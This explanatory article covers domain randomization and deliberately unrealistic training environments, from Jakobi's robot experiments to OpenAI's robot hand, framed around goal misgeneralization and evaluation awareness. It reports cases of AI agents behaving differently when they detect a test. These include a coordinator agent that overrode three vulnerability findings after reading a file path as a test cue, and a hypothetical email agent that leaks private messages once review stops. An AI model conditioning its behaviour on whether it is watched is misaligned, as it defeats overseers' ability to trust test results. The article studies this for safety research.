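# Deliberately Unrealistic Training Environments as a Guard Against Spurious Goal Cues

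## What does it mean to train in an unrealistic environment on purpose?

Training an AI system in a deliberately unrealistic environment means letting it practise in a world its designers have not tried to make lifelike. They might give a simulated kitchen purple walls and an icy floor, then change both for the next attempt, or they might leave out wall texture altogether. The aim is to stop the system from depending on details that exist only in the simulator. Roboticists have used versions of the method for about ten years. The idea is also relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, because a system can learn a wrong goal from an accidental feature of its training, or learn to behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

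### Reward, policies and episodes

The method is used mainly in reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation of its situation and chooses an action. The situation changes, the agent receives a number called the reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game or one walk across a room. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Over many episodes, training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

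A simple case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, nothing else is worth anything, and touching the coin ends the episode. Written out, training searches for a policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity large:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P_{\text{train}}}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

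Here $e$ is a level from the training collection $P_{\text{train}}$, and $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and ending up in state $s_{t+1}$. The sum adds up the rewards of one episode, and the $\mathbb{E}$ averages over episodes. Most of the trouble arises because the system's users care about the same average over a different collection, $P_{\text{deploy}}$, which training may never sample.

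The same ideas apply outside games. For a language model that works as a coding agent, the observation is the text so far, an action is whatever the model writes next (including commands to other programs), and the reward might depend on whether the finished code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "environment" for the world in which such an agent acts during training or evaluation, as opposed to the software that runs the agent in production. Deployment is real use, outside training and testing.

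MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* gives the example of a home robot that learns its chores in a factory and then fails to scrub the sink properly in somebody's kitchen. That robot has lost a skill. A robot could instead keep its skills but use them to pursue something its owner never asked for, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define this as a case where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, $R'$, from the intended $R$. They suspect this kind of failure is more dangerous, since an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

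A better reward may not help, because goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct, as it is when an agent gets 10 points for a coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flaw in the reward its designers wrote.

### Two kinds of spurious cue

The policy fails in such cases because it relies on a spurious cue, a feature with no lasting connection to the task. Spurious cues come in two kinds, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the other.

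A *proxy cue* matches the intended goal during training but can stop matching it later. Suppose the coin is at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" then produce the same moves and earn the same points, so the score doesn't favor either policy. If the coin is moved to the middle of the level, an agent following the first policy stops at the coin, while one following the second may run past it. Such a level is a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the real goal lead to different results. Langosco and colleagues built this setup to see which of the two policies an agent learns.

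A *regime cue* reveals whether the system is in training, in a test or in deployment, and can be as small as a file path. The security company Contrast Security describes a coordinator agent that had to act on reports from three reviewer agents, each of which had found a critical vulnerability in some code. The coordinator was running in a directory called "vulnfactory", after an internal research project on vulnerabilities that agents create, and the company had not noticed that the name was a hint. The agent inferred from the name that the run was a research test and that the vulnerabilities were there on purpose, so it overrode all three findings.

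A scenario can also look like a test because it is too convenient. Many safety tests of language models now run on Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation and plays the user and the computer for the model under test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, observed that without enough guidance the inventing model may supply "suspiciously convenient" tools or results that look obviously fake. If an AI system has a motive to sabotage a project and finds a tool that makes sabotage easy, it has grounds to suspect that the tool was planted. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, use a list of cues that includes exam-like formatting, mock websites and made-up names, questions the model remembers from published benchmarks, and the model's own reasoning about why anyone would make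 such a request. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, whether or not it says so.

A policy built on a proxy cue learns one behavior, which works until the cue and the goal separate. A policy built on a regime cue can learn to behave differently in tests, for example by refusing harmful requests when the file path looks like a test and complying when it doesn't, so its test results would show no problem. Either policy can result from an ordinary learned association, without any scheming by the system. The same fact can also serve as both kinds of cue. If coins lie at the far right in every training level but never outside training, the far right can become a proxy for the coin, and a coin in the middle of the floor is evidence that training is over.

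### Copy reality, scramble it or leave it out

Engineers often try to close the gap between training and deployment by matching the simulated world as closely as they can to the place where the agent will work, according to MIT News. The same approach is now common with language models. *Corecraft*, a training environment for office-type tasks, is designed to mirror the workflows of real professionals.

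Much of the recent effort to imitate real use has gone into tests, and the methods have become rather elaborate. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the model that runs the test a library of real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Souly and colleagues intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers, and used them to rebuild its tools and prompts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the testing model draft several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test then criticised the drafts and picked the one that looked most like real use.

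Some tests will look suspicious however well developers imitate deployment. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from the environment, such as a clumsy fake user, from suspicion that comes from the task. Anthropic uses the same distinction in its work on Petri, where designers can generally avoid inconsistent tools and obviously planted bait, but unusual authority or access to secrets may be what the test is about. A developer who wants to know what a model would do with a chance to sabotage safety research has to offer it that chance, and models rarely get one in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues partly answer this problem by arguing that if the same tasks occur in deployment, they will look just as suspicious there, so the test remains a fair sample. This argument doesn't cover tasks that never occur in deployment.

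Another response is to leave the gap in place and make the details unreliable. Domain randomization does this by randomizing the simulation's features for each episode. Voxel51's *Domain randomization* explains that the designer varies textures, lighting, camera positions and physical properties so widely that the real world amounts to one more variation. The designer doesn't need to know the exact friction of the real floor if the policy already works on floors with a wide range of friction. A related technique, procedural generation, produces whole levels or tasks by algorithm, so that a policy cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

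Degradation instead removes or corrupts detail, on the principle that a policy cannot rely on what it never sees. *Streamlined Robot Training* describes work by Joanne Truong and colleagues, who trained a legged robot to navigate in a deliberately crude simulation. The researchers in the MIT News article, by contrast, removed the random noise that makes an action's outcome uncertain. This also makes the training environment unrealistic, but it removes a difficulty more than a cue, so evidence about it bears only loosely on whether an agent will learn to rely on artefacts.

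Of these methods, degradation is unrealistic on purpose, while close imitation is not, even when it fails and the result looks fake. Randomization can be either, depending on its range. A simulator that varies kitchen lighting between dawn and bright noon is copying the variety of real kitchens, and is best thought of as thorough imitation. One that turns the light green and hangs it under the table is deliberately unrealistic. Procedural generation can also be either, depending on the range of what it generates.

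An unrealistic environment is meant to guard against spurious goal cues by varying the details a policy could learn to rely on, or by leaving them out. Being unrealistic is not enough, because a policy can also learn to rely on the fixed features of an artificial world that never changes. For example, a test suite in which every company is called "Acme" is unrealistic but useless as a guard.

Some people who build training environments think it is a mistake to make them deliberately unrealistic for language models. In *Auriel's RL Pet Peeves Mini-Series*, Auriel argues that models are very good at noticing when an environment is fake, and that their behaviour then gets worse in ways that are hard to predict, as they put in less effort or look for shortcuts.

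### Three claims in one proposal

As a guard against spurious cues, the proposal to train in unrealistic environments makes three claims:

1. Randomizing the artefacts of a training environment, or removing them, stops the policy from relying on them.
2. Training of this kind also yields a policy that pursues the intended goal.
3. It achieves this without teaching the system to recognise when it is in training.

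These claims are separate, and the first could be true while the second is false. If CoinRun's designers randomized the colours, scenery, enemies and layout of every level but left the coin at the far right, a policy might well learn to ignore the colours but could still learn to go right rather than to get the coin. Randomization can only break the associations that the designers randomize, and they may not know which association matters because the coin is so obviously the goal to them.

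Suppose they also randomize the coin's position, the gravity and the colour of the sky. No single setting then reliably predicts anything, but every training level is still strange, and the deployment world is not. Strangeness is the one feature that never varies during training, so the reward never penalizes a policy that would behave differently in ordinary surroundings. A system that can notice this has a better cue for telling training from deployment than any file path. The third claim fails here, even if the agent collected every coin in training.

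A policy's ability to tell training from deployment is harmless if it behaves the same way in both. The danger is that its behaviour depends on which one it thinks it is in. The third claim would then undermine the evidence for the second, because a policy that behaves well in strange environments may do so only there. The worry has some basis in current systems, since OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as one phase of their training went on.

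The three claims also need different experiments. To check for reliance on an artefact, researchers can change the artefact and see whether the behaviour changes too. To check which goal the model has learned, they need a situation in which different goals would lead to different behaviour; a high training score is not enough. Recognition of a test is the hardest of the three to measure, because a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so.

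### Where the proposal comes from

No paper or forum post appears to state all three claims together, but each draws on existing work. The technique and most of the case for the first claim come from robotics, ways to test the second come from research on game-playing agents, and the worry behind the third comes from writing on alignment and from tests of language models.

The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* comes closest to stating the idea in full. It recommends training AI systems on a wider range of decisions, such as whether to help a persuasive user copy the model out of its developer's control. It also recommends varying things that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the context, incidental details and prompt length. As an example of such variation, it cites an early robotics project that used simulated rooms with widely varying wall colours, lighting and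 furniture. But it never calls for unrealistic training. In its analogy of a network learning to recognise forks, it suggests putting odd patterns on some of the objects if such patterns might show up later. The post also says that broader training should help as one method among several but won't solve alignment by itself, which is more modest than the second claim.

Some people have suggested keeping a powerful AI unsure whether it is still in training, so that it behaves well out of caution. This is a different idea from making training unrealistic on purpose. In *Distinguishing test from training*, Soares considers it hopeless for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He points out that reality is the first place large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and the first with far more computing power than the AI has. Reality also has simple laws of physics, whereas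 an invented world like that of the game Minecraft is full of arbitrary choices.

Unrealistic training can work even if the system knows where it is, as long as that knowledge doesn't change its behaviour. The third claim is different, because randomization works by adding arbitrary choices, and Soares argues that these are among the things that would let a clever enough system recognize it was in a simulation.

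## Why would randomizing a feature make a learner ignore it?

The idea that a policy will stop relying on an artefact once the artefact varies at random is older than deep learning. Jakobi (1997) set out the argument in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* and tested it on two robots. Domain randomization became popular much later, but *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, traces it back to this work.

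Jakobi trained his robots by artificial evolution. A program creates a population of small neural networks, called controllers, and lets each one steer a simulated robot through several trials. A controller's fitness is its average score over those trials. The program then breeds new controllers from the high scorers by mixing their settings and altering a few at random. A controller corresponds to a policy, a trial to an episode and fitness to reward, so the argument applies to reinforcement learning with little change.

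Evolving a robot controller takes an enormous number of trials, so roboticists wanted to do it in simulation. Jakobi cites an experiment on a real robot in which 100 generations took 65 hours and produced only a controller that could drive around without hitting things. But no simulation copies the world perfectly, and a controller that does well in simulation may fail on the real robot, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. The usual remedy was a more accurate simulation. Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff had objected that for complicated robots such a simulation would run so slowly, or take so long to design, that it would save no time.

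Jakobi noticed that a simulation only has to be accurate about the things the controller uses. The hard part is making sure the controller uses nothing else.

### What a controller may rely on

The designer first chooses a *base set* of interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals or how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. The parts of the simulation that model these interactions are its *base set aspects*. Everything else in the simulation that a controller could come to depend on is an *implementation aspect*. These aspects exist because the designer has to fill the rest of the simulation with something.

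The difference between a base set aspect and an implementation aspect can be very subtle. Suppose a real sensor returns a value somewhere between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulation has to return a specific number, and the programmer might choose 7. The range of 0 to 13 is a base set aspect because it is true of the real sensor. Always returning 7 is an implementation aspect, and a controller that depends on it will probably fail in the real world.

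Jakobi then names two properties that together are enough for a controller to cross the reality gap. A controller is *base set exclusive* if it depends only on base set aspects. It is *base set robust* if it still works when the modelled interactions differ somewhat from the real ones, as they always will. Jakobi requires only that the robot perform the task reliably in the real world, not that it move the same way there as in simulation.

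His method for producing such controllers has three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the behaviour, and build a simulation that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so much that no controller can score reliably unless it ignores them.
3. Vary every base set aspect from trial to trial as well, enough to cover the likely errors in the model but not so much that no reliable controller evolves.

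The second step depends on each controller's average score across trials. A controller that depends on the sensor returning exactly 7 will do well in trials where it returns 7 and badly in the others. A controller that works with any value below 14 will do well in all of them, so it gets a higher average and leaves more offspring.

Jakobi thought the hardest part was finding the implementation aspects in the first place, since most of them are accidents of programming.

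### Constant noise can become a cue

An earlier experiment shows why adding a lot of noise isn't enough for the second step. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a round robot about 6 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They used a carefully measured simulation with three levels of noise: none, the amount observed on the real robot, and double that amount. At each level, they ran evolution five times on avoiding obstacles and five times on driving towards a lamp. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

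Realistic noise gave the highest average marks on both tasks. For the lamp task, the averages were 5.6 with no noise, 7.8 with realistic noise and 5.4 with double noise. For obstacle avoidance, they were 6.2, 8 and 6.8. The researchers gave these marks by eye and each average covers only five controllers, so the exact figures don't mean much and the individual failures are more informative.

One controller from the noiseless simulation had evolved to turn exactly ninety degrees every time, which took it around the room repeatedly without a collision. The network was effectively blind on one side, but this never mattered in the simulation. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and ran into things.

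A controller from the double-noise simulation also failed on the real robot, because it relied on the extra noise. It used a light sensor on each side to drive the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were barely lit, and the network registered no input. In the simulation, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot lurched forward. Without that noise, the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

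In this case the noise had become a spurious cue. Jakobi later argued that because the extra noise was present in every trial, the controllers had adapted to a single world that was noisier than the real one. He concluded that designers should vary the *level* of noise between trials, along with everything else. If some trials had been quiet, the lamp-seeker would have stood jittering in place during them, which would have lowered its average score.

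The same reasoning applies to any feature that all the trials share, even one as general as being noisy. Jakobi admitted that a designer may find it very hard in practice to ensure that the random versions of an aspect have nothing in common.

### A maze without a maze

Jakobi's first test of the full method was a memory task for the Khepera. The robot drives down the stem of a T-shaped maze and passes through a beam of light from either the left or the right. At the junction it has to turn towards the side the light came from.

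His simulation replaced the T-maze with two separate corridors. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in a T-maze their readings are the same as in an endless straight corridor, which is easy to program. The simulated robot drove down the first corridor and passed the light. After a set distance, the program moved it to the middle of the second corridor and rotated it ninety degrees to face the wall, where it had to go left or right.

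Jakobi's simulation differed from a real T-maze mainly in what lay behind the robot when it chose which way to turn. A real maze has the opening the robot has just come through, but the simulation had a solid wall. Jakobi treated the readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. The sensors returned their maximum values there in some trials, low values in others, and random values in others. A controller could therefore score reliably only if its choice didn't depend on what was behind it.

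He also drew the following afresh for each trial:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Side the light came from | left or right |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |

He also varied the base set aspects for robustness. A random offset to the wheel speeds made the simulated robot curve when it should have gone straight, and the infrared sensors' response changed from trial to trial.

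If the light had always been on the left, its side could have become a proxy cue, like the coin's position in CoinRun. Jakobi could prevent this because he knew exactly which association he wanted the controller to learn.

The simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables. Evolution needed roughly 1,000 generations, or about 4 hours on a workstation of the time, to produce a reliable controller. The same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi loaded a typical evolved network onto a Khepera robot and ran it 60 times in real mazes of three widths, with the light on each side equally often. The robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the training range, and none of the training trials had contained a real junction.

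### Telling shapes apart under disco lights

The other test involved vision. Sussex had a gantry robot, a motorized frame that moved a camera around a small black arena as if it were on wheels. A white paper triangle and square hung on one wall, and the task was to drive to the triangle. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already spent about 36 hours evolving controllers for this task on the real machine. Those controllers were about 80% reliable under the right lighting, but failed if somebody opened the blinds. Researchers at the laboratory then hung lamps over the arena that flashed on and off at different frequencies. The old controllers failed completely under these "disco lights".

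Simulating the flashing lamps faithfully would have taken considerable work. Jakobi left them out and specified only how bright each pixel in the camera image could be, on a scale from 0 to 15. Pixels on the black wall could be from 0 to 13, pixels on a white shape could be 14 or 15, and pixels on the floor or ceiling could have any value.

How the values arose within those ranges was an implementation aspect, which Jakobi varied between trials. In some trials the values changed at random over time, in others they changed only when the robot turned, and in the rest they stayed constant. A controller that depended on either flickering or steady values would therefore fail in some trials. Jakobi also swapped the triangle and the square between left and right, tilted the simulated camera view and shifted the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm.

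Under the real disco lights, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi leaned over the machine and blocked the lamps. In three others, the robot spun past the triangle without stopping and ran out of time.

Randomization requires a more capable learner than a fixed environment does. Jakobi first tried the type of network and the evolutionary program that his colleagues had used on the real gantry, but repeated runs produced nothing reliable. He had to replace them with a more flexible design before any controller could cope with so much variation.

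### Is it the randomness that does the work?

Success rates of 60 out of 60 and 195 out of 200 are impressive, but each comes from a single evolved network. Jakobi also didn't run the same simulations without the variation, so his results alone can't show that the variation was necessary.

In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* (1998), Seth used Jakobi's method to evolve controllers for a Khepera robot that had to return to a charging area, marked by a lamp, before its simulated battery ran out. Controllers evolved in a very noisy simulation worked on the real robot without adjustment, while those evolved in a nearly noiseless one did not transfer well.

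The two groups had also learned different strategies. The low-noise robots drove in straight lines and turned when they met a wall, which happens to bring a robot back to the charger in a predictable arena. When Seth removed the lamp from the simulation, their paths hardly changed, but the high-noise robots began to circle, which suggests that they had been steering by the lamp. More units in the high-noise robots' networks also responded to the light and battery sensors, which is consistent with this.

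Seth's result supports the general idea, but his noisy condition had more noise both within and between trials, so we can't tell which mattered. The case for variation between trials still rests mainly on Jakobi's explanation of the 1995 failures.

Leaving a feature out can have the same effect as randomizing it. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi evolved a controller for an eight-legged walking robot in a simulation so bare that he added no random variation. The sensor model was little more than switches for "obstacle on the left", "obstacle on the right" and "bump in front", and a controller had nothing else to depend on. He reports that the real robot walked and avoided obstacles satisfactorily, though he had no instruments on its legs to document this.

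### Why training cannot choose between some policies

Jakobi's argument relies on the principle that selection acts on scores. Selection removes a controller that depends on an artefact only if that dependence lowers the controller's score in some trial.

In the notation of the previous section, let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be two policies that choose actions with the same probabilities in every situation that occurs in training. They then produce the same episodes equally often, so

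$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi')$$

however differently they would act elsewhere. More episodes of the same kind won't separate them, and neither will a more accurate reward.

Two recent papers apply this to alignment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if two policies behave identically in every tested situation, no behavioural test can distinguish them. He illustrates the theorem with a hypothetical agent that has to cross a bridge over lava on a 10-by-10 grid. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 evaluation layouts. In deployment they are there only half the time, though the lava is just as deadly without them. A policy that takes the safe route when it observes guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't will pass all 1,000 tests, and adding more layouts with guardrails would not reveal the problem.

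The guardrails are a regime cue. They are always present in the evaluation, so the results don't show what the policy does without them. Training with the guardrails always present wouldn't test this either, because a policy that would take the shortcut without them would lose no reward.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) make and extend the corresponding argument about training in *Norms at a Price*. They compare a policy that always follows a rule with one that follows it only when it estimates that someone is scoring the episode. Their example is an email agent that never forwards private messages while its traffic is under review, but forwards a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. Training can use only scored episodes, and someone is by definition scoring each of them, so the two policies look the same in all the available data.

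Baum and colleagues think this makes the problem worse than ordinary goal misgeneralization. Although a developer can move the coin, they cannot score an unscored episode. If trainers disguise scored episodes as unscored ones, a policy can still rely on whatever distinguishes the disguised episodes from truly unscored ones.

That last step requires an observable difference between training and deployment, an assumption Baum and colleagues state explicitly. A policy responds to what it observes, and it cannot directly observe whether its behavior is being scored. If training reproduced every observable feature of deployment, the rule-following policy and the conditional one would have to behave alike in both settings. The remaining risk therefore depends on how often training includes the features that will appear in deployment.

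### An illustration with ten values

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose one feature of the environment, say the colour of the walls, can take ten values, and that deployment always shows value 10. Suppose too that before looking at the walls, an observer would consider training and deployment equally likely. If training shows value 10 in a fraction $q$ of its episodes, then by Bayes' rule

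$$P(\text{deployment}\mid\text{value }10)=\frac{1}{1+q}$$

A policy that misbehaves whenever the walls show value 10 will meet its condition, and lose reward, in the same fraction $q$ of training episodes. Three training designs give these results:

| Training shows value 10 | Chance that value 10 means deployment | Training episodes in which misbehaving on value 10 loses reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% |
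| One time in ten | 91% | 10% |
| Always | 50% | 100% |

If value 10 never appears in training, it identifies deployment perfectly, and training never penalizes a learner for misbehaving when it sees that value, as in the guardrail problem. If training always shows value 10, as a perfect imitation of reality would, the learner can't use this feature to tell training from deployment.

Randomization is the middle row. It barely hides anything, since value 10 still means deployment 91% of the time. But a policy that acts on the cue loses reward in one training episode out of ten, and over thousands of episodes that is a heavy penalty. So for a single feature, randomization can keep behaviour the same in training and deployment even though a policy could still make a good guess about which one it is in. (Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between the two, which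 depends on how much the cue reveals.)

Randomizing a feature only works if the random range includes the real value. A designer who varied the walls thoroughly, but only over values 1 to 9, would still be in the top row.

Real environments have many features, and the protection gets weaker as they add up. Suppose there are twenty independent features like the walls, each with ten equally likely values in training, and deployment shows value 10 on all of them. Each feature considered separately is still in the middle row. The full realistic combination, however, turns up in training with probability

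$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{20}=10^{-20}$$

which in practice means never. Jakobi's maze controller needed about 3 million trials. At that rate a policy that misbehaves only when all twenty features look real would keep a perfect record, and for the combination as a whole we are back in the top row.

The policy wouldn't have to be that exact. Suppose it misbehaves whenever at least ten of the twenty features show value 10. In training, an average of two features show that value, and ten or more do about once in 140,000 episodes, so the penalty for misbehaving has almost no effect on the average score.

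A policy that never uses the features would also keep a perfect record, and it would continue to behave well in deployment. Both policies earn nearly the same reward in training, so the result depends on which one the learning process is more likely to find.

### When is it easier to ignore a cue than to read it?

Jakobi knew that his method depended on this. He claimed that enough variation would make an implementation aspect so much harder for evolving controllers to use reliably than to ignore that designers could be extremely confident of getting a controller that ignores it. He didn't claim that randomization makes using the aspect impossible.

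This was a safe assumption for his robots. The maze controller had ten neurons, each with at most three incoming links, and evolution started from random settings. The real maze certainly differed from the simulation in detectable ways, but a network that small would have needed extra parts to tell the two apart, and those parts would not have improved its fitness during training.

Larger networks detect faint cues easily. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained image networks to identify which of three large, broad collections of internet pictures a picture came from. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Their standard network was right on 84.7% of pictures it had not seen before. A network with only 7,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, still reached 72.4%, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%.

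Much of this seems to come from a cue that nobody had thought to randomize. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the pictures' original sizes differ between collections, and that resizing them to a common size leaves slight traces. Liu and He had concluded that their networks were using the content of the pictures, partly because accuracy held up under random changes of colour and added noise, but those changes don't remove the traces of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that networks could still sort images by collection when the images were computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content. When they grouped real pictures by content alone, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. Jakobi's warning about hidden implementation aspects applies here, even though researchers believed they had already randomized the superficial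 features.

These networks were rewarded for naming the collection, whereas a policy in a randomized environment usually isn't rewarded for working out where it is. So the results show that such cues can be easy to read, but not that a learner will read them unprompted. Liu and He came closer to testing that by training a network on the pooled pictures without telling it which collection each came from, then freezing it and training only a simple final layer to name the collection. Accuracy was still 78%, so much of the information must have been in the network already.

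A learner can sometimes get more reward by using a randomized feature than by ignoring it. If the floor is slippery in some episodes and rough in others, a policy with memory can work out which it is from the first few steps and adjust its gait, which may get more reward than a cautious walk that suits every floor. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), a theoretical paper, stresses the importance of such memory. Training of this kind produces a policy that measures friction instead of ignoring it. That is fine for walking, but if the randomized feature reveals a test, the designer wants the policy to ignore it.

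Baum and colleagues describe two opposing tendencies. A preference for simple solutions favours the policy that never checks whether it is in training, because it has one rule fewer. A preference for reusing existing abilities favours the conditional policy if the network can already tell whether it is in training, because the difficult part is already in place. They consider it an open question which tendency is stronger.

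Jakobi's assumption looks weakest, then, for a large model that learned to recognize artificial situations before the randomized training began. Such a model may also have a reason to act differently in artificial and ordinary situations. Unlike Jakobi's controllers, which had no habits before evolution started, a pretrained language model already has habits for ordinary situations, and training that is always visibly strange may leave them untouched.

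## Did robots trained in unrealistic simulations work in the real world?

They mostly did. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained neural networks for a drone, a robot arm and a five-fingered hand in crude, randomized simulations. The networks then worked on the real machines without any practice on them, though each learned only one task and often failed at it. They were far larger than Jakobi's ten-neuron controller, so they are a harder test of his idea that a learner will ignore whatever varies at random.

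### Random textures

The clearest evidence for training in unrealistic simulations comes from a network that finds objects on a table. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained it on simulated pictures of eight simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube. For every picture, the program gave each surface a random flat colour, gradient or checkerboard. It also moved the lights, shifted the camera by a few centimetres and scattered up to ten irrelevant objects over the table.

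The researchers then took 480 pictures of real tables with a webcam. On average, the network located the target to within 1.5 cm. Its error on simulated pictures was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so it had still adapted somewhat to the simulator. But it was accurate enough for a robot to pick the right shape out of the clutter in 38 of 40 attempts.

The random colours also kept colour from becoming a proxy cue, since only size and shape identified the target.

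Tobin and colleagues also trained networks with parts of the method removed. These are the average errors on real pictures, in centimetres:

| Training | Target alone | With irrelevant objects | Target partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera position | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No irrelevant objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

A network trained without irrelevant objects in its pictures did fine when none were present but worse when some appeared. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy also got much worse when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

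These results show that variety helped, but Tobin and colleagues didn't test an equally varied set of realistic textures. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) had come closer to separating the effects of variety from those of unrealism. They trained a network to fly a small drone along corridors using a single camera. The training used nine simulated hallways with random lighting, furniture and wall textures, some realistic and some not.

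In one real building, the drone flew 164 m with six collisions, or about 27 m per collision. A simpler controller averaged about 12 m per collision. Both controllers had learned from randomized images, so the difference between them doesn't show what randomization contributed.

Sadeghi and Levine compared training sets on an easier task, marking the free space in 620 real corridor images. A network trained on the nine simulated hallways with random textures and lighting beat one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also beat a network trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of a hallway from one of the test buildings. But the realistic training set covered only that hallway, so we still can't tell whether unrealistic variety is better than realistic variety.

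The drone also crashed into a reflective glass door, which looked like more corridor in the camera image. None of the simulated hallways had such a door, and randomizing the colour of the walls could not have prepared the network for one.

Real images can also contain artefacts. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) tested cube-locating networks on real scenes whose appearance the researchers had changed. A network trained on randomized simulated images was off by 1.39 cm, while one trained on 750 real images was off by 3.08 cm. Training the first network further on real images also helped, which suggests that the two kinds of data complement each other.

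### Random physics

A robot that pushes or grips things also has to cope with errors in the simulated physics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 physical parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, which ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times the default. The target's position also varied between episodes, so a policy couldn't succeed by always pushing towards the same spot.

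Some of the policies had a memory, a part of the network that carries information from one moment to the next. The results on the real arm were as follows:

| Policy | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Memory, fixed arm masses | 64% | 22 |
| Memory, fixed puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Memory, fixed time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
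| No memory, everything randomized | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows give the fairest test of randomization, because neither policy had a memory. The difference between 67% and zero is large even with so few trials. Sensor noise mattered a great deal here, although it had made almost no difference to Tobin's network. This inconsistency makes design harder, because designers have to choose what to randomize before they know which features will matter.

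The policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, a change that was not part of its training.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI applied the same approach to a five-fingered robot hand, which is much harder to control. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained it in randomized simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation. The researchers had to choose the randomization ranges by hand, and their choices turned out to be fragile. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, later retested the same policy after changes to the hardware and the simulation, and its average fell from 18.8 successful turns in a row to 4.0.

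Akkaya and colleagues' solution, automatic domain randomization, has the training program set the ranges itself:

1. Start with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In some episodes, set one parameter to the edge of its current range, draw the others at random and record how well the policy does.
3. If the average score at that edge is high enough, widen the range a little. If the score is too low, narrow it.

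The policy therefore begins with one version of the task, and more versions appear as it improves. Two policies were trained on the block task for about two weeks each, with the same settings except for the ranges. The policy with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 turns in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 turns in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand.

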